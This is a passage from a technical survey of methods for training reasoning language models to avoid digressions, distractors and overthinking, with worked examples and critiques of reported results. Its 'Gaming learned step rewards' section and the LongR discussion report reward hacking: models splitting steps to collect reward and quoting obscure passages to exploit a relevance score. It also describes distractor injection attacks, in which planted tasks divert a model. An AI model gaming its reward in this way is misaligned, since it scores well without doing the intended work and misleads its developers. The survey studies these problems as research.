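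The method also doesn't distinguish a digression from useful reasoning if both come before the first stated answer. The remark about runners in heavy rain would receive the same credit as the derivation that follows it.

### Penalising only from the first wrong step

Outcome rewards give no credit for sound reasoning at the start of a failed rollout. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,000 failed rollouts and found that 88% began with at least one correct step. On average, the first error came after 34% of the steps.

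They also restarted the model from these correct openings. On 8 of the 30 questions in the 2025 AIME, all 32 original attempts had failed, but at least one continuation from a correct opening succeeded. However, the model had 32 further attempts from each opening, and up to 32 openings per question, so the same number of fresh attempts might have solved some of those questions too.

VPPO uses a 7-billion-parameter process reward model to find the first wrong step in each incorrect rollout. The model scores each step, and VPPO treats the first step that scores below 0.8 as the error. Tokens before the error get a value of 0.5, tokens from the error onwards get 0, and all tokens in a correct rollout get 1. VPPO averages these values within each rollout, averages those rollout averages across the group, and subtracts the group average from every token's value.

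A group might contain one correct rollout and three wrong ones, one of which has a sound opening that makes up 40% of its tokens. If each token in that opening earns 0.5, the average token rewards for the four rollouts are 1, 0.2, 0 and 0, and the group mean is 0.3. Subtracting the mean gives +0.2 to tokens in the opening and −0.3 to the rest of that rollout. With plain outcome rewards, every token in that rollout would get −0.25. Sound openings also provide a training signal when every rollout is wrong, whereas GRPO provides none in that case.

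If most rollouts are correct, the group mean can exceed 0.5, which gives the sound opening a negative advantage. For models that already reason well, Liu and colleagues set these negative advantages to zero.

Using VPPO instead of GRPO raised average accuracy across eight mathematics benchmarks from 33.7% to 35.4% on one 4-billion-parameter model, from 42.9% to 44.8% on another, and from 36.6% to 38.0% on an 8-billion-parameter model. It also raised pass@128 on the AIME by 2.5 to 6.6 points, so protecting good openings does not seem to have reduced the range of questions the models could solve.

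VPPO addresses a different fault from SWAP. It does not change how correct rollouts are rewarded, so harmless digressions in them still receive credit. A process reward model also tends to accept statements that are true but irrelevant, so the remark about pencils in 1987 would count as part of a sound opening and earn a reward even in a failed attempt.

### Gaming learned step rewards

A model in training will exploit any flaw it finds in its reward, scoring well without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. This is called reward hacking. DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the R1 project and dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, gives three reasons: general reasoning does not divide clearly into steps, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, and a learned judge "inevitably leads to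 reward hacking" and needs repeated retraining.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek used neural reward models for general tasks such as writing, but only in the final 400 steps of a 1,700-step training stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

Later experiments partly support this. Liu and colleagues tested an earlier method that averages a process reward model's scores into the reward, which directly rewards the language model for high-scoring steps. It did worse than plain GRPO on all three of their models, by 1.4 to 3.1 points. VPPO, which uses such scores only to locate an error, did better than GRPO. A yes-or-no boundary leaves less room for exploitation than a score the model can keep raising. It is also easier to check, since existing benchmarks test how well a process reward model finds the first error. Each VPPO training step took only about 1.1 times as long as a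 GRPO step.

The model still gamed Liu and colleagues' first version, without having to fool the judge. The prompt asked for numbered steps, and a program identified each step by its number. The model learned to split one large step into many small ones, which moved text that would have belonged to the first wrong step into the rewarded opening. The researchers fixed this by withholding the reward from the last part of each opening, a stretch as long as the prompt. The number of steps fell and accuracy improved, though they say they chose the length empirically and that the model's behaviour is poorly understood.

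SWAP and DASH don't use a learned judge, so DeepSeek's point about retraining doesn't apply to them. SWAP also partly protects against step inflation. It splits the trace by token count, so the model cannot create steps by numbering them. The progress rewards in a trace also always add up to the best log-probability minus the starting one. In the pencil example, that total is −0.1 − (−2.0) = 1.9, however many steps the trace contains.

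However, the total does not depend on how the model reaches the answer, so a model could get most of it by stating a guess early and justifying it afterwards. Li and colleagues report that steps with positive gains became more common after training, which they interpret as the removal of useless text, but spreading the same progress over more of the steps would also produce that change. With DASH, a model could avoid the penalty for drifting by not stating an answer until the end, because the program would then find no earlier correct answer.

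## Training on questions with irrelevant material added

Penalising irrelevant steps requires identifying them, and the available labels are unreliable. Developers can avoid much of this problem by adding irrelevant material to the training questions. Because they know which material is irrelevant, they can reward the model for answering correctly despite it or for picking out the relevant material, without penalising digressions directly.

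Distractors can also make an ordinary outcome reward more informative. GRPO provides a training signal only when a group of rollouts contains both right and wrong answers. If a model answers a question correctly 95% of the time, a group of three rollouts contains both only 14% of the time. If a distractor lowers the success rate to 70%, this rises to 63%, and many of the failed rollouts will have followed the distractor. Training then makes those rollouts less probable, but it still rewards rollouts that digress and reach the correct answer.

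*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of training on synthetic school arithmetic problems with controlled amounts of irrelevant context. Training with strong distractors improved results both on problems like those in the training set and on problems that differed from them.

### NoisyInstruct and the Rationale-Aware Reward

Lee and colleagues, who measured untrained models with NoisyBench, also built a training set called NoisyInstruct. Each example has up to four components: a question, its answer, a hint and a distractor. The hint is an encyclopedia-style passage that gives useful background or a method without stating the answer. For example, the hint for a question about two lines that touch a parabola explains how to find the requested sum without calculating each slope.

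The prompt contains the question alone, the question with a hint or a distractor, or all three. The mixture matters because a model trained only with distractors could learn to ignore everything except the question, which would make it unfit for tasks that depend on documents.

The questions come from a training collection published by NVIDIA that covers mathematics, coding, science, conversation, safety and several languages. The distractors are the same three kinds as in NoisyBench (random documents, random chats and hard negatives), but the random documents and chats come from different datasets.

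The Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE) adds a second reward, for identifying the helpful information, to the one for a correct answer. The model copies or paraphrases this information inside a marked span. A judge model gives 1 if the span matches the passage the dataset labels as helpful and 0 if it doesn't.

The table shows the effect on three invented rollouts for the pencil question, assuming the two rewards have equal weight. Lee and colleagues also sampled three rollouts per question.

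| Rollout | Answer | Marked material | Advantage, outcome reward | Advantage, outcome + RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 7 boxes of 12 | +0.71 | +1.41 |
| B | 84 | Opened in 1987 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| C | 74 | 7 boxes of 12 | −1.41 | −0.71 |

RARE makes the advantage of rollout B negative, even though its answer is correct. It also provides a training signal when all three answers are correct but only some of the marked spans are. But RARE still scores the rollout as a whole, so if rollout A had discussed 1987 at length before marking the right material, training would reinforce that discussion too.

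### Results on three models

Lee and colleagues compared five conditions: the untrained model, a prompt designed for finding information in long inputs, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, and reinforcement learning with both an outcome reward and RARE. All training used NoisyInstruct. The scores below are harmonic means over the 11 NoisyBench datasets, recalculated from the individual scores in the paper.

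| Model | Distractor | Untrained | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Outcome reward | Outcome + RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Random document | 35.7 | 34.8 | 21.2 | 38.1 | 44.6 |
| | Random chat | 34.8 | 32.6 | 21.7 | 39.2 | 40.8 |
| | Hard negative | 24.6 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Random document | 11.6 | 12.0 | 8.9 | 19.5 | 24.4 |
| | Random chat | 23.0 | 16.7 | 17.5 | 21.6 | 26.5 |
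| | Hard negative | 6.3 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Random document | 45.5 | 45.5 | 32.1 | 46.2 | 47.6 |
| | Random chat | 49.4 | 48.6 | 34.6 | 50.3 | 50.5 |
| | Hard negative | 41.6 | 42.2 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

The recalculation changes one result substantially. For Qwen3-4B with random documents, the paper reports an average of 55.5 with RARE, a gain of 55% over the untrained model. The harmonic mean of its 11 scores is 44.6, so the gain is 25%, and the lead over the outcome reward alone shrinks from 17.4 points to 6.5. Most of that lead comes from one dataset of logic problems, where the score rises from 15.9 to 33.4; without it, RARE leads by 1.9 points. The abstract of the version listed for the ICLR 2026 conference still says that RARE "significantly strengthens resilience", but gives no figure for the gain.

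A bigger problem is that the untrained scores don't match the paper's main benchmark results. For Qwen3-4B, they are 8 to 12 points lower, although the appendix names the same version of the model for both. Measured against the higher baselines, training with RARE would have lowered the scores with random documents and random chats, and raised the score with hard negatives by less than a point. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the untrained score with hard negatives is 6.6 points higher than in the main results, so the gain there could be larger than reported.

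The comparison between the two rewards avoids this problem if Lee and colleagues tested both trained versions in the same way. In all nine rows, RARE's ordinary average over the 11 datasets is higher than the other reward's, by 0.3 to 3.7 points. But each set of three rows tests the same pair of trained models, so there are only three independent comparisons.

The gains are smallest for the largest model. With random chats, the outcome reward raises Qwen3-30B-A3B's score by 0.9 points, and RARE adds another 0.2. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

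Fine-tuned models scored lower than the same models without fine-tuning in eight of the nine rows. Lee and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities as it learns new ones. The harmonic mean exaggerates one of these losses. With random documents, the 8-billion-parameter model's harmonic mean falls from 11.6 to 8.9 because its score on one tool-use test drops from 1.7 to 1.1, but its ordinary average rises from 36.2 to 41.3.

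An alternative is to remove the distractors from the prompt before the model starts reasoning. Lee and colleagues tried three methods that use a language model to refine or reorganise the context, and none noticeably improved robustness. The methods often left in some irrelevant material and sometimes removed information that the task needed.

The training comparison lacks an important control, a model trained by reinforcement learning on the same questions without distractors. Some of the improvement over the untrained models may therefore come from more practice at answering questions. The models trained with RARE also improved on NoisyBench questions that had no distractors, which is consistent with this explanation.

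It is also unclear whether RARE works by teaching models to find relevant passages. Lee and colleagues report that the share of distracted traces fell during training, which fits that explanation. But if this were the main effect, the gains should be largest on tasks that supply relevant documents. Averaged over the three kinds of distractor, RARE does help Qwen3-4B more on those tasks, raising its score by 5.1 points while lowering it by 0.7 on the AIME. However, it lowers the 8-billion-parameter model's score by 0.2 on the document tasks and raises it by 3.4 on the AIME, where the only relevant material is the question itself.

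### Training against planted tasks

An attacker can deliberately add a distractor to a prompt, such as an unrelated task, so that the model works on it and neglects the user's question. *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested supervised fine-tuning and preference training as defences, separately and in sequence.

They gave prompts containing planted tasks to several strong reasoning models and had a judge model sort the responses. They used correct responses that ignored the planted task as examples to imitate, and wrong or distracted responses as the rejected halves of preference pairs. They discarded prompts that every model handled well, since these offered little to learn from.

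Zhang and colleagues then filtered the fine-tuning examples for relevance. A language model estimated what share of the sentences in each response added a correct step towards the answer, and what share clearly related to the question or helped justify the answer. They dropped any response that scored below 20% on either measure and kept the 5,100 with the highest averages. For preference training, they kept 1,500 pairs. The method selects whole responses that contain little irrelevant text, but it doesn't edit the traces or penalise individual steps.

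The table shows accuracy on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, and on MATH-500. The first column of figures shows the accuracy of untrained models on ordinary prompts, and the other columns show accuracy on prompts with planted tasks.

| Model | Test | Ordinary prompt | Untrained | Preference training | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, then preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Knowledge | 80.3% | 13.7% | 14.4% | 60.7% | 60.6% |
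| | Mathematics | 93.4% | 42.8% | 38.7% | 89.8% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Knowledge | 84.0% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 55.8% | 57.8% |
| | Mathematics | 94.4% | 28.3% | 27.7% | 75.5% | 76.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-mini | Knowledge | 74.9% | 7.2% | 7.6% | 54.5% | 55.1% |
| | Mathematics | 91.2% | 37.5% | 36.1% | 78.3% | 79.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Knowledge | 63.2% | 30.2% | 30.0% | 38.5% | 39.0% |
| | Mathematics | 87.2% | 77.9% | 77.5% | 81.9% | 81.7% |

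Fine-tuning produced almost all of the improvement. It raised the accuracy of the two Qwen models and the Phi model on these tests by 40 points or more, but all three still scored lower than on ordinary prompts. The DeepSeek model was less vulnerable to begin with and gained less.

Preference training alone changed accuracy by −4.1 to +1.3 points across all four models and five tests. This may be because other models wrote both responses in each pair. If the model being trained would rarely write either response, learning to rank them may do little to change its own responses. The small number of pairs could also explain the result.

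Adding preference training after fine-tuning usually changed accuracy by a few points at most. The exception is the DeepSeek model, whose reported instruction-following score with planted tasks rose from 18.5% to 56.6%. The higher figure is probably an error, because it is slightly above the 56.4% the model scored without planted tasks, and no other model gained more than 2 points from this step on the same test.

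The defence also worked unevenly across tasks. When the models had to judge which of two responses was better, the combined training raised Qwen3-8B from 5.8% to 57.3% but lowered the DeepSeek model from 5.2% to 3.2%.

Fine-tuning succeeded here but failed on NoisyBench, perhaps largely because the distractors were of different kinds. A planted task includes an instruction to work on it, and a few thousand examples may be enough to train a model to ignore such instructions. Hard negatives contain no instruction, so the model has to distinguish relevant from irrelevant material in each case. The training data also differed, since Zhang and colleagues kept only carefully filtered responses to prompts that had misled some models.

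Models that resisted planted tasks better sometimes wrote longer responses. On MATH-500, Phi-4-reasoning-mini used about 4,000 tokens after preference training alone and 11,300 after fine-tuning, while its accuracy more than doubled. A length penalty would have discouraged these longer but more accurate responses.

### Scoring relevance without a judge

RARE needs a gold reference for every question. *LongR* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids that requirement in reinforcement learning on long documents, where most of the text is typically irrelevant to the question. The prompt invites the model to quote passages from the document in its reasoning. A separate, frozen model with 4 billion parameters then scores each quotation by how much the question and document help to predict it.

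Let L(s) be the average negative log-probability per token that the frozen model assigns to quotation s on its own, and L(s | x, c) the same quantity when it also sees the question x and the document c. The reward for the quotation is

r(s) = 1 − L(s | x, c) / L(s)

If the average is 4.0 without the document and 0.4 with it, the reward is 1 − 0.4/4.0, or 0.9. A common phrase that the model could have predicted without the document earns little. Yu and colleagues average the reward over the distinct quotations in a trace and give 0 if there are none. A correct answer earns 2 and the right format earns 1, so a good quotation is worth a little under half as much as a correct answer.

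The formula depends on relevance only because the frozen model sees the question as well as the document. A question about box sizes makes a quotation about box sizes more likely than a quotation about the year the shop opened. The document alone makes any passage quoted from it easier to predict, whether or not it is relevant, because the model can copy it.

Yu and colleagues tested this with documents that contained two facts, each involving a random identifier. They changed only the question, keeping the document and both quotations the same, and the quotation that answered the question always scored higher. In another test, relevant evidence always outscored irrelevant sentences with rare names (by 0.25 on average), numerical records (0.32) or details specific to the document (0.40).

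Irrelevant quotations can still earn a positive reward. The reward is the average score of the quoted passages, so in one illustration where the relevant evidence scores 0.91 and a distractor 0.38, quoting both earns about 0.65. Averaging therefore discourages a model that has found the evidence from adding irrelevant passages, but a model that has not found it still earns more by quoting something irrelevant than by quoting nothing.

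The exact form of the reward matters. The table gives scores on LongBench v2, a set of 503 multiple-choice questions about long documents.

| Objective | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned starting model | 25.7 | 26.6 |
| Outcome reward only | 30.4 | 32.8 |
| Plus absolute gain, L(s) − L(s \| x, c) | 31.6 | 32.4 |
| Plus 1 if the relative gain exceeds 0.5, otherwise 0 | 34.0 | 34.1 |
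| Plus relative gain (LongR) | 35.4 | 36.2 |

The absolute gain helped little because the models learned to exploit it by quoting long-winded or obscure passages. Such passages are hard to predict without the document, so they leave more room for improvement. Dividing by L(s) removes most of that incentive.

The outcome-only models in this table used a prompt that did not explicitly invite quotation, so the prompt could have caused some of LongR's lead. Yu and colleagues therefore trained another 8-billion-parameter model with the quotation prompt but no reward for quotations. It scored 31.8, and LongR scored 36.2. This control makes the evidence for LongR's reward stronger than the evidence for RARE. With 503 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2 points from the choice of questions alone, so the 4.4-point lead is encouraging but not conclusive. When the same trained LongR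 model was tested again with different random seeds, it scored between 35.8 and 37.8.

The evidence that LongR reduces spurious paths is weaker. In a task where the model has to find one fact in a mass of unrelated text, Yu and colleagues counted how often it cited anything else. The counts were nearly the same with LongR as with the outcome reward alone. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that LongR's reward does not encourage indiscriminate quotation, but it also did not make the model cite fewer distractors.

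### Quoting without using, and unfamiliar distractors

RARE's need for gold references limits where it can work. A language model wrote most of the hints in NoisyInstruct, and a misleading hint can train a model to favor the wrong material. Many tasks also have no relevant passage to mark in advance. A proof, for example, may depend on an idea that appears nowhere in the prompt. LongR doesn't need references, but it still needs passages to quote and a known final answer.

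Both rewards also score what the model quotes, but neither checks whether the reasoning uses it. In one sample response, a model trained with RARE works through a physics problem, reaches the answer, and only then writes the marked span, which repeats the calculation. Such a span can match a gold reference without influencing the answer. With LongR, a model could quote the right passage and then guess the answer or recall it from memory. A developer could check for this by changing the quoted fact in the prompt and seeing whether the answer changes accordingly.

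The tests provide little evidence of how models handle distractors unlike those in training. Zhang and colleagues used the same categories of planted task for training and testing. NoisyInstruct and NoisyBench contain the same three kinds of distractor, and a language model wrote the synthetic hard negatives for both by the same procedure. The models did, however, face much longer inputs than they had trained on, since training prompts were limited to 4,096 tokens and most distractors in the benchmark exceed 12,000.

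Training a model to disregard inserted documents may also not help with questions like the birthday-paradox one, where the misleading feature is part of what the model has to read.

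## Fine-tuning on edited traces and preferred continuations

A model trained on rewards alone has to find better traces by sampling them. Other methods build the better trace directly, either by deleting parts of a trace the model wrote or by making the model continue a line of reasoning it had dropped. The original and the new version then form a preference pair.

### Deleting low-value text from correct traces

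Wu and colleagues build such pairs during reinforcement learning. Their method, CLORE, samples eight responses to each question and keeps the correct ones. A second language model with 4 billion parameters edits each correct trace. It is prompted to delete repetition, illegible or irrelevant passages, and reasoning that continues after the solution, without paraphrasing, reordering or adding anything. If the edited trace no longer gives the correct answer, CLORE discards the edit. Otherwise the two versions become a preference pair, and training adds a preference loss with weight λ to the ordinary reinforcement learning loss.

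Editing only correct traces keeps the edits small, because wrong traces usually contain more low-value text. The edited traces therefore stay close to what the model might have written itself.

Three published edits removed 26%, 62% and 49% of the characters in the traces. In the first, the editor removed a working check that confirmed the answer. In the second, the model had solved the problem correctly and then ran a check in code, which reported a mismatch because of rounding. The model wrote about 2,000 more characters trying to resolve the mismatch, and the editor removed both the check and this text.

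The pencil question gives a short invented pair. The log-probabilities, also invented, are totals over all the tokens in each trace.

| Version | Trace | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Shops in 1987 often sold pencils in paper sleeves. 7 boxes of 12 make 84. Check: 12 × 7 = 84. The answer is 84. | −35 |
| Edited | 7 boxes of 12 make 84. The answer is 84. | −20 |

### The order of the terms in CLORE's loss

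Wu and colleagues state that the edited trace should be preferred. They use a version of the DPO loss without the frozen reference copy, and the form that matches their stated preference is

L = −log σ( β [ log P(edited | x) − log P(original | x) ] )

The paper prints the two log-probabilities in the opposite order to the form above. With β at 0.1, raising the edited trace's log-probability from −20 to −15 increases the printed loss for the pencil pair from 1.70 to 2.13, so minimising it would push the model back towards the digression. The same change reduces the loss in the form above from 0.20 to 0.13.

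The printed order could be a misprint, but an appendix supports it. According to the appendix, the reinforcement learning update acts on the edited trace and makes that trace more probable, while the preference term keeps the model close to the text it originally wrote. The main text is less clear about which trace the update uses.

An experiment that varied the weight λ supports the appendix. Removing the preference term gave the shortest responses and lower accuracy on most benchmarks, while raising λ from 0.05 to 0.2 kept responses longer. A term that favoured the edited traces should have had the opposite effect on length, so Wu and colleagues probably trained with the printed loss. If so, responses became shorter because training reinforced the edited traces, not because it preferred them, and CLORE's results would be weak evidence that preference pairs themselves help.

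The corrected form usually provides little training signal because its loss is already small when training starts. Each deleted token removes a negative term from the trace's total log-probability, so the edited trace tends to be more probable than the original already, as in the pencil example.

### CLORE's effect on accuracy and length

Wu and colleagues added CLORE to four training methods. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that here includes a penalty on overlong responses, and Training Efficient rewards correct responses for being shorter than others to the same question. The table below shows averages across five mathematics benchmarks, and each cell gives the result without CLORE, then with it.

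| Starting model | Training method | Average accuracy | Average tokens | AIME 2025 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GRPO | 52.2% → 52.3% | 3,081 → 2,460 | 33.0% → 32.1% |
| | DAPO | 53.0% → 51.3% | 2,461 → 1,966 | 33.7% → 30.0% |
| | Training Efficient | 51.7% → 51.6% | 2,816 → 2,640 | 31.2% → 32.0% |
| | ThinkPrune | 50.3% → 52.1% | 2,723 → 2,302 | 29.0% → 31.7% |
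| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO | 43.8% → 45.7% | 963 → 597 | 16.5% → 15.2% |
| | DAPO | 33.3% → 44.0% | 605 → 568 | 7.0% → 9.5% |
| | Training Efficient | 38.4% → 37.4% | 347 → 257 | 9.4% → 6.2% |
| | ThinkPrune | 44.1% → 43.3% | 755 → 547 | 10.0% → 9.8% |

Average length fell in all eight comparisons, by 6% to 38%. Average accuracy rose in four and fell in four, and accuracy on the AIME fell in five. The largest gain, almost 11 points, was over a DAPO model that was about 10 points worse than the GRPO model, so it may be due more to the poor baseline than to CLORE.

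The paper summarises each result in a single efficiency score that combines accuracy and length, which can hide a loss of accuracy. Adding CLORE to DAPO raises the printed score on the AIME from 1.02 to 1.12, although accuracy falls by 3.7 points. With the same data, the formula in the paper's appendix instead gives a fall from 0.75 to 0.49.

Another complication is that most tests of the DeepSeek model limited responses to 8,192 tokens. Shorter traces are more likely to finish within that limit, so some gains in accuracy may come from fewer truncated responses. The untrained DeepSeek model scored only 73.0% on MATH-500 in these tests, compared with 92.8% in the tests for *SmartSwitch*, which allowed 32,768 tokens. Stricter answer matching could also explain part of that gap.

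There is better evidence that CLORE changes what the traces contain. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, plain GRPO increased repetition compared with the untrained model, and adding CLORE reduced it. According to three commercial judge models, the traces also contained less text that was illegible or irrelevant. However, the editing slows training and requires more hardware. With GRPO on that model, the average training step took 320 seconds instead of 194 and needed a third GPU.

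### Cutting the trace after the answer

In *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) make a single cut in the trace instead of many small deletions. A program finds the first sentence in the trace that contains the correct answer. That sentence may fall mid-calculation, so the method tries successive stopping points from there until the model, when prompted for a final answer, gives the correct one and ends its reasoning. The model then writes a new response to the user from the shortened trace.

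The edited rollout joins the original in the same GRPO group. A successful edit scores 1, a correct rollout without an edit scores 0 and a wrong rollout scores −1. If a group contains two correct originals and their successful edits, the scores are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the originals get an advantage of −1 despite being correct. To avoid penalising the reasoning that led to the answer, the method leaves out of the update the opening that each original shares with its edit. It also adjusts GRPO's limit on updates, which would otherwise block much of the learning from the edited endings. In training, 87% of sampled rollouts had a successful edit.

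Wei and colleagues tested three models on mathematics, science and coding.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO with a length penalty | Dynamic rollout editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 71.8%, 17,407 tokens | 71.5%, 16,739 | 70.5%, 17,051 | 72.3%, 12,545 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.6%, 13,609 tokens | 63.2%, 13,365 | 62.6%, 13,030 | 63.9%, 10,572 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 80.8%, 14,572 tokens | 78.7%, 13,238 | 79.1%, 13,710 | 79.8%, 10,979 |

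Traces became 22% to 28% shorter, mostly in the part after the answer had appeared. The largest model was a point less accurate than its untrained version, but more accurate than the versions trained with other methods. The comparison of lengths is not quite fair, because Wei and colleagues stopped training with their own method once traces were short enough on a validation set, but generally trained with the other methods for a fixed 100 steps.

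Protecting the shared opening seems to matter. Without that protection, the reasoning before the first correct answer shrank the most and accuracy later declined.

### Penalising switch words during generation

Neither kind of edit is aimed at a model that drops a good approach before it reaches an answer. The earliest remedy for this involved no training. In January 2025, Wang and colleagues, whose study of underthinking defined the problem, changed how the model chooses its next token. A language model gives every token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If z is the logit of a switch word such as "alternatively", the method replaces it with

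z′ = z − α, for the first β tokens of each new approach

and leaves it unchanged afterwards. They set α to 3 and β to 600. A switch word that would have had a probability of 50% then has one of about 5% until the current approach is 600 tokens long.

With the penalty, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 38.3% to 44.1% for QwQ-32B-Preview and from 73.8% to 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1's switch words fell from 13.8 to 5.7 per response. Prompting DeepSeek-R1 to finish every idea lowered its accuracy to 72.4%. Stronger penalties did not reliably help. With α at 20, extending the penalty from 300 to 700 tokens slightly lowered accuracy on earlier AIME questions, from 39.4% to 38.3%.

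Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, applied a similar penalty throughout the response to 50 words that express hesitation or a change of direction, including "wait", "but" and "perhaps". They focused mainly on quantized models, which store each parameter with fewer bits to save memory. After strong compression, a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave 139 wrong responses on MATH-500 in which it had reached the right answer and then abandoned it, up from 19 before compression. The penalty reduced that number to 58.

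On average across this model's compressed versions and five benchmarks, the penalty shortened reasoning by 12% to 23% while accuracy held steady or improved slightly. Output from uncompressed models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters was also 6% to 10% shorter. Accuracy did fall on some individual benchmarks, from 35.1% to 31.7% on coding for one compressed 8-billion-parameter model and from 80.4% to 77.6% on MATH-500 for another. These figures use the best penalty strength for each model, so they probably overstate the benefit a developer would get from a strength chosen in advance.

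The controls make it more credible that the hesitation words themselves affect reasoning length and accuracy. Penalising 50 random tokens changed almost nothing, and making the hesitation words more likely lengthened reasoning by up to 445% and lowered accuracy by up to 34%. Suppressing these words helped on average, but some of them may have been useful, since many of the switches in ARBOR's analysis were justified.

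### SteadyThought

In *SteadyThought*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) object to suppressing all switches between approaches, because a model that has taken a wrong path needs to be able to leave it. They try to discourage only the switches that abandon a workable approach. They call each stretch of reasoning between two switches a thought.

The model first answers olympiad-level mathematics problems. A program splits each trace at its blank lines and detects switches either by one of nine phrases, such as "another approach", or by high entropy on both sides of a break. The entropy test catches less obvious changes of direction, such as "Let me think about the coordinates". For each model, the researchers set the entropy threshold at the lowest value for which at least 80% of the detected breaks were real switches.

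The model then continues each thought, given only the question and that thought. The method makes words such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively" almost impossible to produce, so the model has to continue to an answer. If the answer is correct, this continuation becomes the preferred response and the original continuation becomes the rejected one. Otherwise, the method discards the thought. This produced between 1,757 and 2,054 pairs from 1,051 initial responses per model.

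The loss compares the two continuations. Let x be the question, T the thought, y⁺ the preferred continuation with n⁺ tokens, and y⁻ the rejected one with n⁻ tokens. Then

L = −log σ( (β/n⁺) log P(y⁺ | x, T) − (β/n⁻) log P(y⁻ | x, T) − γ )

Dividing by length turns each total into an average per token, and γ is the margin by which the preferred continuation should win.

In the race puzzle, the thought could be step 3, "suppose Ana came second. Then Ben came third." The forced continuation is "Cleo came last, so Dev won." The rejected continuation is the rest of the original trace, which tries Ana in third place, returns to the correct case and checks the answer twice. Both continuations end with the right answer, so the pair teaches the model to prefer the direct route rather than to avoid an error.

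Suppose the preferred continuation has 10 tokens and a log-probability of −4, and the rejected one has 60 tokens and a log-probability of −18. The per-token averages are −0.4 and −0.3, so the model slightly favours the rejected continuation. With β at 2 and γ at 1, the expression inside σ is −0.8 + 0.6 − 1 = −1.2, and the loss is 1.46. If training moves the averages to −0.2 and −0.9, the loss falls to 0.51. Without the division by length, the preferred continuation would already lead by 14, so the loss would be close to zero and training would barely change the model.

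### SteadyThought's results

Peng and colleagues trained four models, each on its own continuations. The table gives averages over two mathematics competition benchmarks, one set of school arithmetic problems and one coding benchmark. The third column shows results for an earlier method that almost bans hesitation words during generation.

| Model | Untrained | Words nearly banned | SteadyThought |
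|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 55.4%, 6,682 tokens | 52.5%, 3,845 | 57.3%, 4,680 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.2%, 6,122 tokens | 81.1%, 4,762 | 84.2%, 4,011 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 79.7%, 5,001 tokens | 75.9%, 3,724 | 82.0%, 4,036 |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.9%, 5,681 tokens | 85.7%, 4,670 | 87.8%, 4,520 |

The results of the near-ban support the objection to blanket suppression, at least for the two DeepSeek models. The 14-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME fell from 60.4% to 49.2% with the near-ban but rose to 64.6% with SteadyThought. Training on English problems also shortened responses to Chinese mathematics questions by 38% and 58% in the two models tested and raised accuracy, so the models did not just learn to avoid certain English words.

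The gains in accuracy are less certain than the savings in tokens. All the tests stopped responses at 14,336 tokens, and the untrained models averaged about 9,000 to 11,300 on the AIME, so many of their attempts probably hit the limit before finishing. Qwen3-8B scored 62.1% before training and 64.6% after. Wei and colleagues gave the untrained version of the same model up to 40,960 tokens, and it scored 75.4%. SteadyThought may therefore help mainly by letting the model finish within a tight limit rather than by improving its reasoning.

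Most of Qwen3-8B's average gain comes from coding, where its score rose from 71.8% to 83.2%. Wang and colleagues' penalty raised the same score to 81.1% while shortening responses by less than 1%. The 71.8% score before training may have been unusually low.

A comparison of training methods supports the use of pairs. Supervised fine-tuning on the forced continuations shortened the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses about as much as SteadyThought did, but it lowered AIME accuracy from 27.5% to 20.8%, while SteadyThought raised it to 30.8%. DPO on the same continuations barely changed response length. Peng and colleagues attribute this to DPO's sensitivity to the length difference between the two responses, which dividing by length corrects.

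Training on these pairs probably affects more than persistence. The list of suppressed words also includes "check", "verify" and "again", so the preferred continuations contain little explicit checking. A model trained on them may learn to check its work less, as well as to switch approaches less.

### When giving up is right

Every SteadyThought pair favours continuing the current thought. The filter determines which thoughts appear in the data, but no pair contains a thought that the model was right to abandon. A model could therefore lower its loss by switching less often in all cases, without learning to recognise a promising approach.

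Step 2 of the race puzzle is a justified dead end. If the model has to continue from there, it will probably give a wrong answer, and the method will discard a thought that could teach a model when to give up. The forced continuation could also drop the assumption without using any of the suppressed words and reach "Dev" anyway, in which case the method would record a hopeless thought as promising. Comparing the success rate from each thought with the success rate from the question alone would expose many such cases.

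The discarded thoughts could also supply pairs that favor switching over continuing, when the original trace left a failing approach and reached the right answer. A judge model considered only about 8% of a sample of discarded thoughts potentially viable, so there should be plenty of material. However, one failed continuation would not be enough to show that an approach was failing. If a thought leads to the right answer half the time, a single attempt has a 50% chance of failing, but eight independent attempts have only a 0.4% chance of all failing.

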